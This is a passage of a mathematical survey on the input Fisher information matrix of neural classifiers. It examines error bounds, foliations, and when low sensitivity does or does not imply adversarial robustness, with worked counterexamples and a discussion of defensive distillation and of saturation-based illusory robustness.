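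Zhang and colleagues bound the error using the third derivatives of the divergence. If none of these exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the error is at most $\frac{1}{6}Md^3\|\delta\|_\infty^3$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the bound is about 150,000 times $M$, so it guarantees very little unless $M$ is tiny. For a ReLU network, these derivatives also don't exist at some inputs.

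They also measured the error on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using four networks they had trained adversarially. At 8/255, the errors ranged from 0.000027 for a vision transformer to 0.0017 for a DenseNet-121. Every error was less than a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue of $G(x)$, and they conclude that the error can be ignored.

The error matters relative to the divergence itself, not relative to the largest eigenvalue. For the ResNet-18, the largest eigenvalue was 0.77 and the error was 0.00068. If every pixel value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\delta$ averages between 0.0004 and 0.0034, depending on the other eight eigenvalues. An error of 0.00068 would be a large fraction of that average or exceed it. For a perturbation along the top eigenvector, the quadratic term could be above 1, and the same error would be negligible.

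### A bound on the largest eigenvalue

A small perturbation of Euclidean length $r$ has a squared Fisher length of at most $\lambda_{\max}(G)\,r^2$, so the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}(G)$, limits how far the output can move. A bound on this eigenvalue separates the effect of softmax from that of the rest of the network.

Let $B = \mathrm{diag}\,p - pp^\top$, and let $\|J\|$ be the largest factor by which $J$ stretches any vector. Then $\lambda_{\max}(G) \le \lambda_{\max}(B)\,\|J\|^2$. Zhang and colleagues bound the eigenvalues of $B$ using Gershgorin's theorem, by which every eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix lies in at least one of a set of intervals, one per row. Each interval is centred on the row's diagonal entry, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the row's other entries.

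In row $k$ of $B$, the diagonal entry is $p_k(1-p_k)$. The other entries are $-p_kp_j$, and their absolute values also add up to $p_k(1-p_k)$. The interval therefore runs from 0 to $2p_k(1-p_k)$, and

$$\lambda_{\max}(G) \le 2\max_k\, p_k(1-p_k)\,\|J\|^2.$$

The paper's main text states this as Theorem 3 but omits the factor of 2, which makes the stated theorem false. The omission looks like a slip, because the factor appears in the appendix version, which includes the proof, and in the softmax entry of the paper's list of component norms.

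An example with two classes and opposite logits shows that the bound needs the factor of 2. Let the input be a single number $x$, with logits $ax$ and $-ax$. The gap between the logits is $2ax$, so $G = 4a^2p(1-p)$. The Jacobian has entries $a$ and $-a$, so $\|J\|^2 = 2a^2$, and the bound with the factor of 2 is $4a^2p(1-p)$, which equals $G$. Without the factor, the bound would be half of $G$.

With more classes, the bound is usually loose. If ten classes are equally likely, the largest eigenvalue of $B$ is 0.1, but the bound is 0.18. The outer factor can also be far too large, because equality requires the direction that $J$ stretches most to line up with the direction to which softmax is most sensitive. Zhang and colleagues say this alignment is unlikely.

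$\lambda_{\max}(B)$ approaches its upper limit of 0.5 as two classes come to share all the probability equally. It is only 0.1 when ten classes are equally likely, so the output is not most sensitive where the classifier is most uncertain overall.

### Distance through the output image

Picot and colleagues start by defining distance using paths in input space. As the image changes along a path from $x$ to $x'$, the output traces a curve in the simplex, and $G$ gives the length of that curve. The distance is the smallest length over all such paths.

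One of the conditions they list for this to work is that $G(x)$ is positive definite, meaning that every direction has positive length. They then prove that $G(x)$ is singular for a softmax classifier. The condition fails whenever the input has more than $K-1$ numbers, which is the case for every image classifier discussed here. To solve this, they place the output image inside the whole simplex, derive the closed-form distance there, and use it for the output image as well.

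The derivation is correct for the simplex, but the last step doesn't follow in general. Any input path produces a curve in the simplex, so the simplex distance is never longer than the path distance. It can be shorter, because the shortest route across the simplex may go through distributions the classifier never produces.

For an extreme case, take three classes and a single input number $t$, with logits $-t$, $t$ and 10. At $t=-20$, the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.99995. As $t$ increases, the output moves along one edge of the triangle to near the corner for class 3, where class 3 has a probability of 0.9999 at $t=0$. It then follows another edge towards the corner for class 2, ending at $t=20$. The path has length 6.23, but the simplex distance between its endpoints is only 3.14, because the direct route runs along the edge between classes 1 and 2. As we make the predictions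 more certain, these lengths approach $2\pi$ and $\pi$.

This classifier's output can't follow the direct route because $t$ is its only input. Suppose we add an unbounded second input $s$ and change the third logit to $10-s$. Raising $s$ lowers the probability of class 3, and the two inputs together can produce any distribution in the interior of the triangle. The path distance between the same two outputs drops to 3.14, the same as the simplex distance.

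The definition has another problem, even with two classes. Path distance depends on the two inputs, not only on their outputs. If the logit gap is $x^2$, the inputs $-2$ and $2$ give identical outputs, so the closed formula gives a distance of zero. But every path between them passes through $x=0$, where the classes tie, so the path distance is 2.60.

The distances do agree in some useful cases:

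- For a linear softmax classifier with unrestricted inputs and a Jacobian that can change all the logit gaps independently, they agree everywhere. The input can follow any route through the interior of the simplex, and moving between inputs with the same output costs nothing.
- For any classifier that is smooth near $x$ and where $G(x)$ has rank $K-1$, they agree for small enough perturbations. The outputs near $p(x)$ then fill a small region of the simplex, which contains the direct route. How far this extends depends on the network.
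- For two classes, the simplex distance is also the distance within the output image, provided that the allowed inputs form one connected set. It may still be shorter than the path distance between the inputs, as the last example shows.

This is no reason to avoid the closed formula in a training penalty, where a defender only needs to know how different the outputs are at a clean image and a perturbed one. But the Fisher–Rao distance it gives is not, in general, the actual distance on the classifier's statistical manifold, so Picot and colleagues can't use that property to argue that it is preferable to KL.

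### Level sets and foliations

The directions in the kernel of $G(x)$ fit together into surfaces, and the class probabilities are constant on each one. You can keep changing an image without changing these probabilities by moving in a kernel direction and recomputing the kernel as you go, just as you can stay at the same altitude on a hill by following a contour line and adjusting your heading as it bends.

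Where the output is smooth and the rank of $G$ is constant, the images reachable in this way form a smooth surface. These surfaces never cross, and together they fill the space. This division is called a foliation, and each surface is a leaf. If $G$ has rank 9, the leaves for CIFAR-10 have 3,063 dimensions. An attacker who moves only within a leaf cannot change the classifier's output.

At each image, the output changes along up to $K-1$ directions at right angles to the kernel. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel call the surfaces that follow these directions the transverse foliation and use it to design a two-step attack. With two classes, such surfaces always exist wherever the output is smooth and $G$ is not zero, because there is only one direction and following it traces a curve.

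With more classes, surfaces tangent to these directions may not exist. If you take a small step in one direction, then a step in another, then reverse the first and reverse the second, you may not return exactly to where you started. When the directions are tangent to a surface, any small displacement that remains also lies along that surface; otherwise it may point in a new direction. The Lie bracket of two direction fields measures this displacement. By Frobenius's theorem, smooth direction fields spanning a constant number of dimensions fit together into surfaces exactly when their brackets add no new directions.

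Tron and Fioresi (2024) tested this in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks via the Data Information Matrix*, using networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes. They counted the dimensions that the nine directions span at 100 random points in the input space, before and after adding their brackets.

| Activation function | Directions that change the output | After adding brackets |
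|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 9 |
| GeLU | 9 | 44.84 |
| Sigmoid | 9 | 45 |

Nine directions have 36 pairs, so the largest possible result is 9 + 36 = 45. The sigmoid network reached 45, and the GeLU network almost did. The transverse surfaces don't exist for these two networks, but the surfaces on which the output stays constant still do, because they are the sets of inputs that share an output.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the logits are a linear function of the image plus a constant, so their Jacobian doesn't change. The directions that change the output are then the same at every point, and the transverse leaves are flat and parallel. GeLU and sigmoid are curved, so these directions vary from point to point.

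On a transverse leaf, every direction has positive length, so $G$ gives a proper metric. *Cartan moving frames* develops numerically stable formulas for computing its curvature. But if $G$ has rank $K-1$ and there are at least three classes, the curvature is 1/4 for every network and at every input, the same as on a sphere of radius 2. This is because small pieces of the leaf correspond one-to-one with pieces of the simplex, and $G$ gives both the same lengths. The curvature therefore cannot distinguish a robust network from a fragile one. The two can still differ in how large a pixel change it takes to cross a given piece of the sphere, which can be computed from $G(x)$.

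### Kinks and changes of rank

The description in terms of smooth leaves fails where ReLU units switch on or off. For example, a classifier with two classes and one input $x$ might have a logit gap of $\max(0,x)$. For negative $x$, the output is always an even split, so $G=0$, its rank is 0, and the whole half-line is a single leaf. For positive $x$, the rank is 1 and each point is its own leaf. $G$ jumps from 0 to 0.25 at $x=0$, where the gap has a kink.

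Tron and Fioresi prove that such places are rare in a precise sense. As long as all the probabilities are positive, the rank of $\mathrm{diag}\,p - pp^\top$ is $K-1$, so softmax never causes a change of rank. Only the Jacobian can, and in a ReLU network it changes only where the input to some unit is zero. Each such condition defines a piece of a hyperplane within a region where the earlier layers are linear. There are finitely many pieces, and together they have zero volume. (The proof sets aside the case in which a unit's input is exactly zero throughout a region, since that would require a coincidence in the trained weights.)

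A randomly chosen image therefore almost certainly lies at a smooth point, where $G(x)$ and the surrounding leaves are well defined. The rank can still differ on opposite sides of a kink, so Tron and Fioresi use *singular* foliations, whose leaves may have different dimensions.

Although the kinks have zero volume, an adversarial perturbation of 8/255 can cross many of them, and the Jacobian can change at each one. The value of $G$ at the clean image describes the output exactly only for infinitesimal steps. In a ReLU network, even the linear formula for the logits holds only up to the first kink.

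### Do datasets lie on the leaves?

Grementieri and Fioresi hoped that the low rank of $G$ would reveal a low-dimensional structure in the data. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel credit them with showing that training data lie on the leaves of a foliation. But every point lies on some leaf, so this is informative only if many data points share one leaf or a few leaves. Tron and Fioresi are more cautious. They say that the earlier work could not establish the link and that the reduction in dimension remains a conjecture.

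Their own experiments used a small convolutional network with ReLU units, trained on MNIST to 98% accuracy. They computed the eigenvalues of $G$ at 10,000 points from each of six sources: MNIST, three other datasets of similar format (handwritten letters, Japanese characters from KMNIST, and clothing from Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 images cropped and converted to greyscale, and uniform random noise. They also retrained the last layer for 30 epochs on each of the four other image datasets to see how well the features learned from digits transferred. The eigenvalues in the table are medians on a logarithmic scale.

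| Inputs | Largest eigenvalue (log) | Ninth eigenvalue (log) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −3.10 | −13.40 | 98% |
| Letters | 0.09 | −12.56 | 80% |
| KMNIST | 0.34 | −11.17 | 75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.57 | −11.54 | 81% |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 0.67 | −9.34 | 33% |
| Noise | 1.17 | −6.66 | – |

The eigenvalues are clearly smallest on MNIST and largest on noise. They also differ widely from one another at a typical input, and on MNIST the largest and the ninth are about ten logarithmic units apart. Although the rank may be nine, a small step in some of the nine directions barely changes the output.

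Tron and Fioresi suggest that the ninth eigenvalue could measure how different a dataset is from the training data, and that a smaller difference would predict better transfer. The evidence is thin. Greyscale CIFAR-10 has the largest ninth eigenvalue of the four datasets used for retraining and by far the lowest accuracy, but the other three are not in the expected order. Fashion-MNIST has a larger ninth eigenvalue than the letters dataset and a slightly higher accuracy. Tron and Fioresi describe the transfer results as a proof of concept that is not quantitatively conclusive.

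Saturation is a simpler explanation for the small eigenvalues on MNIST than Tron and Fioresi's interpretation that the data lie close to points where the rank drops. A network with 98% accuracy gives most digits a probability close to 1 for one class, which makes $p_k(1-p_k)$ tiny for every class and shrinks all the eigenvalues of $G$. Before training, when nothing would make a network especially confident on digits, Tron and Fioresi did not find the small eigenvalues concentrated around MNIST. Dividing all the logits of the trained network by 10 would raise the largest eigenvalue at very confident inputs without moving the kinks or changing the rank anywhere.

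## When low sensitivity does and does not mean robustness

Papers on the geometry of classifiers often treat low sensitivity as a sign of robustness. Zhang and colleagues write that the input Fisher matrix is small where a classifier is highly confident, "indicating a stable and robust region", and that small perturbations can easily flip the prediction where the classifier is uncertain. Inferring robustness from low sensitivity fails in some very simple cases, but a weaker version of the inference holds and gives a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary.

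### Distance and decision

As the cat examples showed, a short move of the output can change the decision while a long one leaves it unchanged, partly because of where the output starts. The output (0.51, 0.49) is at a Fisher–Rao distance of 0.02 from an even split, and moving it by 0.04, to (0.49, 0.51), flips the decision. The output (0.99, 0.01) is 1.37 from an even split, so moving it by 1.17, to (0.6, 0.4), doesn't change the decision.

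Picot and colleagues' argument that a flat output protects the decision therefore holds only when the top class is far enough ahead. If no perturbation in the ball can move the output by more than 0.04, a prediction of 0.99 is safe, but a prediction of 0.51 may not be.

Zhang and colleagues' version may not avoid this problem. A confident output is far from a tie in the simplex, but the attacker changes pixels, and a very small change to the image can still be enough to produce a tie.

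### Rescaling a linear classifier

Suppose the gap between a two-class linear classifier's logits is $s$ times the distance from its decision boundary. At an input at distance 1, the gap is $s$, and the input Fisher matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $s^2p(1-p)$. Changing $s$ rescales the logits but does not move the boundary.

| $s$ | Probability of the predicted class | Fisher eigenvalue at the input | Distance to the boundary |
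|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.420 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.166 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 1 |

The eigenvalue peaks at about 0.44 near $s=2.4$ and falls towards zero on both sides. When $s$ is small, the logits hardly respond to the input. When $s$ is large, the logits respond strongly, but softmax saturates and $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the growth of $s^2$. All five classifiers make the same decision on every input, so they are equally robust.

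The less robust of two classifiers can even have the smaller eigenvalue. If the input is at distance 0.01 from the boundary instead of 1, and the gap grows by 2,000 per unit of distance, then the gap at the input is 20 and the eigenvalue is 0.008. This eigenvalue is about 24 times smaller than that of the classifier with $s=1$, whose boundary is 100 times further away.

Zhang and colleagues derive a formula in an appendix that makes the problem plain. When one class is far ahead, they approximate the largest eigenvalue as

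$$\lambda_{\max}(G) \approx e^{-g}\,\|\nabla g\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two leading logits. Adding 10 to the gap without changing its gradient divides the eigenvalue by about 22,000. The extra 10 does make the prediction safer, since the attacker has a larger gap to close, but if the gradient is constant the distance to the boundary only grows in proportion to the gap. And if the gap grew because somebody multiplied the logits, the distance doesn't grow at all.

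The logistic model that Picot and colleagues use to illustrate flat and steep outputs has the same ambiguity. Its logit gap is $\theta^\top x$, so halving $\theta$ flattens the plot of the probabilities without changing any decisions.

### Defensive distillation

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues published a defence that produces saturation as a side effect. Defensive distillation uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides the logits by $T$ before computing the probabilities. It has four steps:

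1. Train a network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again at that temperature.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

In step 3 the network learns to make its logits large enough to compensate for the division by $T$. In step 4 the division is gone but the large logits remain. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that on MNIST the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at $T=100$.

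In the original experiments on MNIST, the attack's success rate against distilled networks fell from 91% at $T=1$ to 24% at $T=5$ and 0.5% at $T=100$. Carlini and Wagner then modified the attack, mainly by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing gradients. The modified attack produced the wrong class they had chosen on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed slightly more pixels. This comparison gives no sign that distillation helped, though Carlini and Wagner warn that it isn't entirely fair because they designed the modifications to work on distilled networks.

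In a longer paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain why many earlier attacks had failed. A distilled network was usually so saturated that its gradients were rounded to zero. An input Fisher matrix computed from equally rounded probabilities would also be zero, the best possible score. (Vanishing gradients are not the whole explanation. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.)

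Their new attacks used differences between logits and succeeded on every image. The table gives the average perturbation size when the target was a randomly chosen wrong class. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

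Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That seems fair for MNIST, where they also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of only −0.05 between the temperature and the average $\ell_2$ distance. But it understates the CIFAR-10 result, where the attacker needed perturbations almost twice as large. Even so, those perturbations were only 0.023, below the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), so the gain is far smaller than a fall in attack success from 91% to 0.5% would suggest.

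### Saturation in later defences

It is easy to saturate a network by accident. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, studied text classifiers, which attackers try to fool by changing words or letters instead of pixels. They trained the language model DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of film reviews. It correctly classified 88.96% of unmodified reviews and 17.82% of reviews altered by TextFooler, an attack that replaces words.

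Scaling up the logits of the finished model raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%, although the model's prediction for every input stayed the same. An attacker can undo this by rescaling a private copy of the model until its confidence is reasonable, finding adversarial examples for the copy, and submitting them to the original. This brought accuracy back to 17.82%.

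Several of the attacks in this study rely on how much the predicted probabilities change when a word changes, so saturation can also disrupt an attack that never computes a gradient. Scaling the logits down until the average confidence was 50.00007% had a similar but weaker effect. Accuracy under an attack that alters letters rose from 20.11% to 32.18%, then fell to 21.98% once the attacker tuned the scale. This corresponds to the top row of the table for the linear classifier, where the probabilities barely change because the logits barely change.

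Raina and colleagues also found that a published adversarial training method made the model almost 100% confident because the method normalised gradients during training. The model's accuracy under the TextFooler attack fell from 56.54% to 18.36% after recalibration.

Training at a high temperature, by contrast, changes the weights and can move the decision boundary. With a training temperature of 200, recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.79% to 26.83%, while accuracy on unmodified reviews fell by one point. This gain remained after the correction for scale, so some of it is probably real robustness, though it is much smaller than the gain from saturation.

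An attack sometimes needs to enlarge the logits rather than shrink them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), Hitaj, Masi and colleagues tested a defence that gives more weight during adversarial training to images near the decision boundary. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD was 53.76%, but fell to 43.89% when the attack multiplied the logits by 10. The same multiplication weakened the attack against ordinary adversarial training, raising accuracy from 46.73% to 52.61%.

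Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to multiplying the logits, which restores a larger gradient. A larger gradient alone should make little difference to an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. But the multiplication also makes the gradient depend more on the strongest competing class and less on the others, which may point the attack in a better direction.

AutoAttack includes attacks that avoid these problems. Croce and Hein's logit-ratio loss divides the gap between the logits of the correct class and its strongest competitor by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling the logits does not change the adversarial example that the FAB attack returns.

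There is a similar remedy for the Fisher eigenvalue. With two classes, the gap $h$ divided by the length of its gradient is a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, and

$$\frac{h}{\|\nabla h\|} = \frac{h\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(G)}}.$$

For the linear classifier this equals 1 at every scale, so the eigenvalue is useful, but only in combination with the confidence. For a real network the estimate can still be badly wrong, because the gradient may change between the input and the boundary.

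### Directions that ought to change the output

An attacker can also change an image's true class, as judged by a human, without changing the classifier's output. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls the result an invariance-based adversarial example.

On CIFAR-10, small steps in at least 3,063 of the 3,072 independent input directions have no first-order effect on the classifier's output. This result describes only the classifier, so it is no reason to think that these directions are irrelevant to what the picture shows.

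Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with an invertible network, which loses no information about the image. Some of its final numbers are the logits, and the rest are not used for classification. They combined the logits from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs. The network was a reasonable classifier, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18. They found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152 by using gradient descent to make the logits of one image approximately match those of another.

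They also trained a network to tell apart two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

These are large changes, so they don't refute a claim about small perturbations. But *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports such examples inside the norm ball too. Classifiers trained to be robust within the ball were *more* vulnerable to them than undefended classifiers.

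This matters for any training penalty that pushes the output to stay constant throughout a ball, since a constant output is correct only if the true class is also constant there. Robust accuracy can't detect the error, because it is calculated using the original label for every image in the ball. The seriousness of the problem depends on the size of the ball. The limit of 8/255 for photographs is meant to be too small to change what a picture shows. If it is that small, invariance is not the main concern at that limit.

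### How far an output is from a tie

From here on, assume the true class is constant within the ball, so robustness only requires that the classifier's decision stay the same. To turn low sensitivity into a guarantee, we need to know how far the output can move before the top class changes.

Let $a$ be the top class and $b$ any other. The square-root map sends a distribution $p$ to the point $u = 2\sqrt{p}$ on a sphere of radius 2. A tie between $a$ and $b$ means $u_a = u_b$, which is the equation of a plane through the centre of the sphere. The sine of the angle between $u$ and this plane is $(\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{p_b})/\sqrt{2}$. Doubling the angle gives the Fisher–Rao distance to the nearest tie between the two classes:

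$$d_{ab}(p) = 2\arcsin\left(\frac{\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{p_b}}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Replacing $\sqrt{p_a}$ and $\sqrt{p_b}$ by their average, then rescaling all the square roots so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives that tie. The square roots stay nonnegative, so the nearest tie is in the simplex. The distance shrinks as $p_b$ grows, so the nearest tie is always with the runner-up, and the distance to it depends only on the two largest probabilities.

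The cat image, with logits 3, 2 and 0, is 0.47 from a tie with dog and 0.96 from a tie with truck. Any perturbation that moves its output by less than 0.47 leaves the decision as cat. Whether a longer move changes the decision depends on its direction. The earlier change to logits of 3, 0, 2 moves the output nearly twice that far, but the decision is still cat.

Even a completely certain prediction is only $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, from the nearest tie.

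### A guarantee from a bound over a ball

The square root of the largest eigenvalue of $G(x)$ is the fastest rate at which the output can move per unit of Euclidean distance in the input. Suppose this rate is at most $L$ at *every* point within distance $r$ of $x$, and let $d$ be the distance from the output at $x$ to its nearest tie.

1. Take any input $x'$ in the ball. The straight line from $x$ to $x'$ stays inside the ball.
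2. As the input moves along this line, the output traces a curve of length at most $L\|x'-x\|$.
3. The Fisher–Rao distance between the two outputs can't exceed the length of that curve.
4. If $L\|x'-x\| < d$, the output therefore hasn't reached a tie, and the decision is the same at $x'$.

The nearest tie is at least $d/L$ away from $x$, or at least $r$ away if $r$ is smaller.

The closed-form distance can be shorter than the route the output actually takes, but never longer, so here it errs on the safe side.

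For CIFAR-10 the requirement is demanding. A perturbation of 8/255 in every colour value has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Even if the prediction at the clean image is completely certain, this argument needs $L$ to be below $1.57/1.74 = 0.90$, so the largest eigenvalue must stay below 0.82 at every point within that Euclidean distance. With the cat image's probabilities, the limit drops to 0.074. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Zhang and colleagues had a largest eigenvalue of 0.77, but they measured it at the clean images, and it could be much larger elsewhere in the ball. (A version of the argument that measures steps in the $\ell_\infty$ norm would avoid the loss from converting to Euclidean length.)

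### The comparison with the logit margin

A Lipschitz constant gives a simpler guarantee, without information geometry. Suppose a two-class classifier has a logit gap of 4 at $x$, and the gap changes by at most $\Lambda$ (the Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance. The gap has to fall to 0 before the decision changes, so the decision boundary is at least $4/\Lambda$ away from $x$.

The same information gives a weaker guarantee under the Fisher metric. The output moves at a rate of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\|\nabla h\|$. Since $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is never more than 1/2, we can take $L = \Lambda/2$. By Picot and colleagues' two-class formula, the distance from a gap of 4 to a tie is

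$$2\arctan(e^2) - \frac{\pi}{2} = 1.30.$$

Dividing by $\Lambda/2$ gives a guarantee of $2.60/\Lambda$, about 35% shorter than $4/\Lambda$.

The loss comes from using one worst-case rate for the whole route. The output can move at that rate, $\Lambda/2$, only at a tie. When the gap is 4, softmax is fairly saturated and the output can move at no more than $0.13\Lambda$. The Fisher–Rao distance is short because of this saturation, which the bound on the rate does not take into account.

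The mismatch grows with the gap. With a gap of 10, the logit guarantee is $10/\Lambda$ and the Fisher guarantee is $3.11/\Lambda$. The Fisher distance to a tie never exceeds $\pi/2$, however large the gap, so the Fisher guarantee never exceeds $\pi/\Lambda$.

For the linear classifier and an input at distance 1 from its boundary, $\Lambda$ equals $s$ and the logit guarantee is exactly 1 at every scale. The Fisher guarantee falls from 0.96 at $s$ = 1 to 0.87, 0.56 and 0.31 at $s$ = 2, 5 and 10. The classifier's actual robustness is the same at every scale, but saturation makes it look safer if we examine the eigenvalue only at the input, and less safe if we use the Fisher guarantee.

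### Local bounds

A bound that applies only near $x$ can recover much of the loss. For the linear classifier with $s=10$, the gap stays above 5 within a distance of 0.5 from $x$, and the output moves at a rate of at most $L=0.82$. The output at $x$ is 1.56 from a tie, so reaching one would take an input change of at least $1.56/0.82=1.91$. This is more than 0.5, so the whole ball of radius 0.5 is safe. A larger ball reaches closer to the boundary and needs a larger $L$. The best radius gives a guarantee of 0.71, compared with 0.31 from the global bound.

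We can improve the guarantee further by dividing the ball into thin shells around $x$ and using a separate bound in each. As the shells get thinner, the guarantee for this classifier approaches the true distance of 1, so in the limit the Fisher calculation gives the same guarantee as the logits.

The Fisher guarantee can also be better than the logit guarantee. Suppose the gap starts at 10 and falls at a rate of 20 until it reaches 6, then at a rate of 4 until it reaches zero. The boundary is 1.7 away. The logit guarantee uses the steepest rate, so it is only $10/20 = 0.5$. Under the Fisher metric, the output never moves faster than 2, even in the steep part, because softmax is saturated there. The Fisher guarantee is therefore $1.56/2 = 0.78$. A Fisher bound is useful for a network whose logits change quickly only where its predictions are very confident.

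It is hard to prove that a bound holds at every point of a ball. Computing the eigenvalue at a sample of points doesn't prove it, since the attacker can choose a point outside the sample. Zhang and colleagues relate the eigenvalue to a local Lipschitz constant of the logits, defined as the largest value of $\|J\|$ in a ball around $x$. By the earlier bound on the eigenvalue, a small Lipschitz constant guarantees a small eigenvalue at $x$. Robustness would need the reverse guarantee, but a small eigenvalue at $x$ doesn't limit how quickly the logits change, at $x$ or elsewhere in the ball. Training a network to have small eigenvalues at the training images therefore guarantees robustness only if the eigenvalues also stay small between those images and the nearest boundary.

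## What Fisher eigenvalues predict in trained networks

A small Fisher eigenvalue at one image guarantees little about the surrounding ball, but it could still be a good predictor that the image is hard to attack in practice, because trained networks are not arbitrary functions. Researchers have used the eigenvectors of $G(x)$ to construct attacks, and its eigenvalues to score robustness and detect adversarial examples.

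### The top eigenvector as an attack

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) were the first to test these ideas systematically, in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*. Their attack searches for the perturbation of a given Euclidean length that maximizes the KL divergence between the original and perturbed outputs. For a small perturbation $\delta$, this divergence is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top G(x)\,\delta$, so the best direction is the eigenvector of $G(x)$ with the largest eigenvalue.

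Power iteration finds this eigenvector without building the matrix. Let $g_y$ be the gradient of $-\log p_y$ with respect to the input.

1. Start with a random vector $\eta$ of length 1.
2. For each class $y$, compute the number $g_y^\top\eta$ and multiply $g_y$ by it.
3. Average the resulting vectors, weighting each class by its probability. The average equals $G(x)\,\eta$.
4. Rescale the average to length 1, call it $\eta$, and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.
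5. Choose between $\eta$ and $-\eta$, which have the same Fisher length, by taking the one that raises the loss.

The method works because each multiplication by $G(x)$ stretches the part of $\eta$ along the top eigenvector more than the rest. On CIFAR-10 it took 0.28 seconds, compared with 1.49 for a full eigendecomposition. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each round needs 1,000 gradients. Averaging instead over about 200 labels drawn from the classifier's output cut the time from 48 seconds to 3.

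For each image, Zhao and colleagues then searched for the smallest step along the eigenvector that changed the predicted class, and did the same for a single step along the gradient of the loss. The table gives the average Euclidean lengths of these steps, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and network | Gradient: size | Gradient: images fooled | Eigenvector: size | Eigenvector: images fooled |
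|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.11 | 94.98% | 1.80 | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10, small VGG | 1.11 | 95.21% | 1.06 | 97.85% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 100% | 0.47 | 100% |

The eigenvector perturbation is smaller than the gradient perturbation on all three datasets, by 15% on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and only 2% on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues conclude that eigenvectors characterise robustness better than gradients do, but I would call the results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet a tie or close to one.

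The same paper tested whether these perturbations transfer between networks. On MNIST, perturbations of length 2 computed on two ordinary networks fooled adversarially trained versions of them 22.5% of the time on average. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained versions fooled the ordinary networks 80.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the asymmetry. One possibility is that the few directions that still change a robust network's output also affect most other networks, whereas an ordinary network is also sensitive to many directions that affect only that network.

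### Where the eigenvector differs from the gradient

With two classes, the two attacks are identical. The input Fisher matrix is $p(1-p)\,\nabla h\,\nabla h^\top$, where $h$ is the logit gap, so its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along $\nabla h$. The loss also depends on the input only through $h$, so its gradient lies along the same line.

With three classes, the directions can differ a lot. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, as input and gives cat a probability of 0.4 and dog and truck 0.3 each. Raising $a$ by 1 raises the cat logit by 1. Raising $b$ by 1 raises the dog logit by 3 and lowers the truck logit by 3.

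To first order, changing $b$ doesn't affect the loss, because dog gains what truck loses. The gradient therefore points along $a$, and an attacker who follows it must lower $a$ by 0.29 to produce a tie. $G(x)$ has an eigenvalue of 0.24 along $a$ and 5.4 along $b$, so its top eigenvector points along $b$. Changing $b$ by 0.096, a third of the change needed along $a$, is enough for dog to tie with cat.

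This advantage depends on two wrong classes being about equally likely. The cat image from earlier has probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so dog is the only likely wrong class. If the three logits have perpendicular gradients of equal length, the eigenvector and the loss gradient at that image are only about 4 degrees apart. Most images probably have one main wrong class, which would explain why the measured gains are so small.

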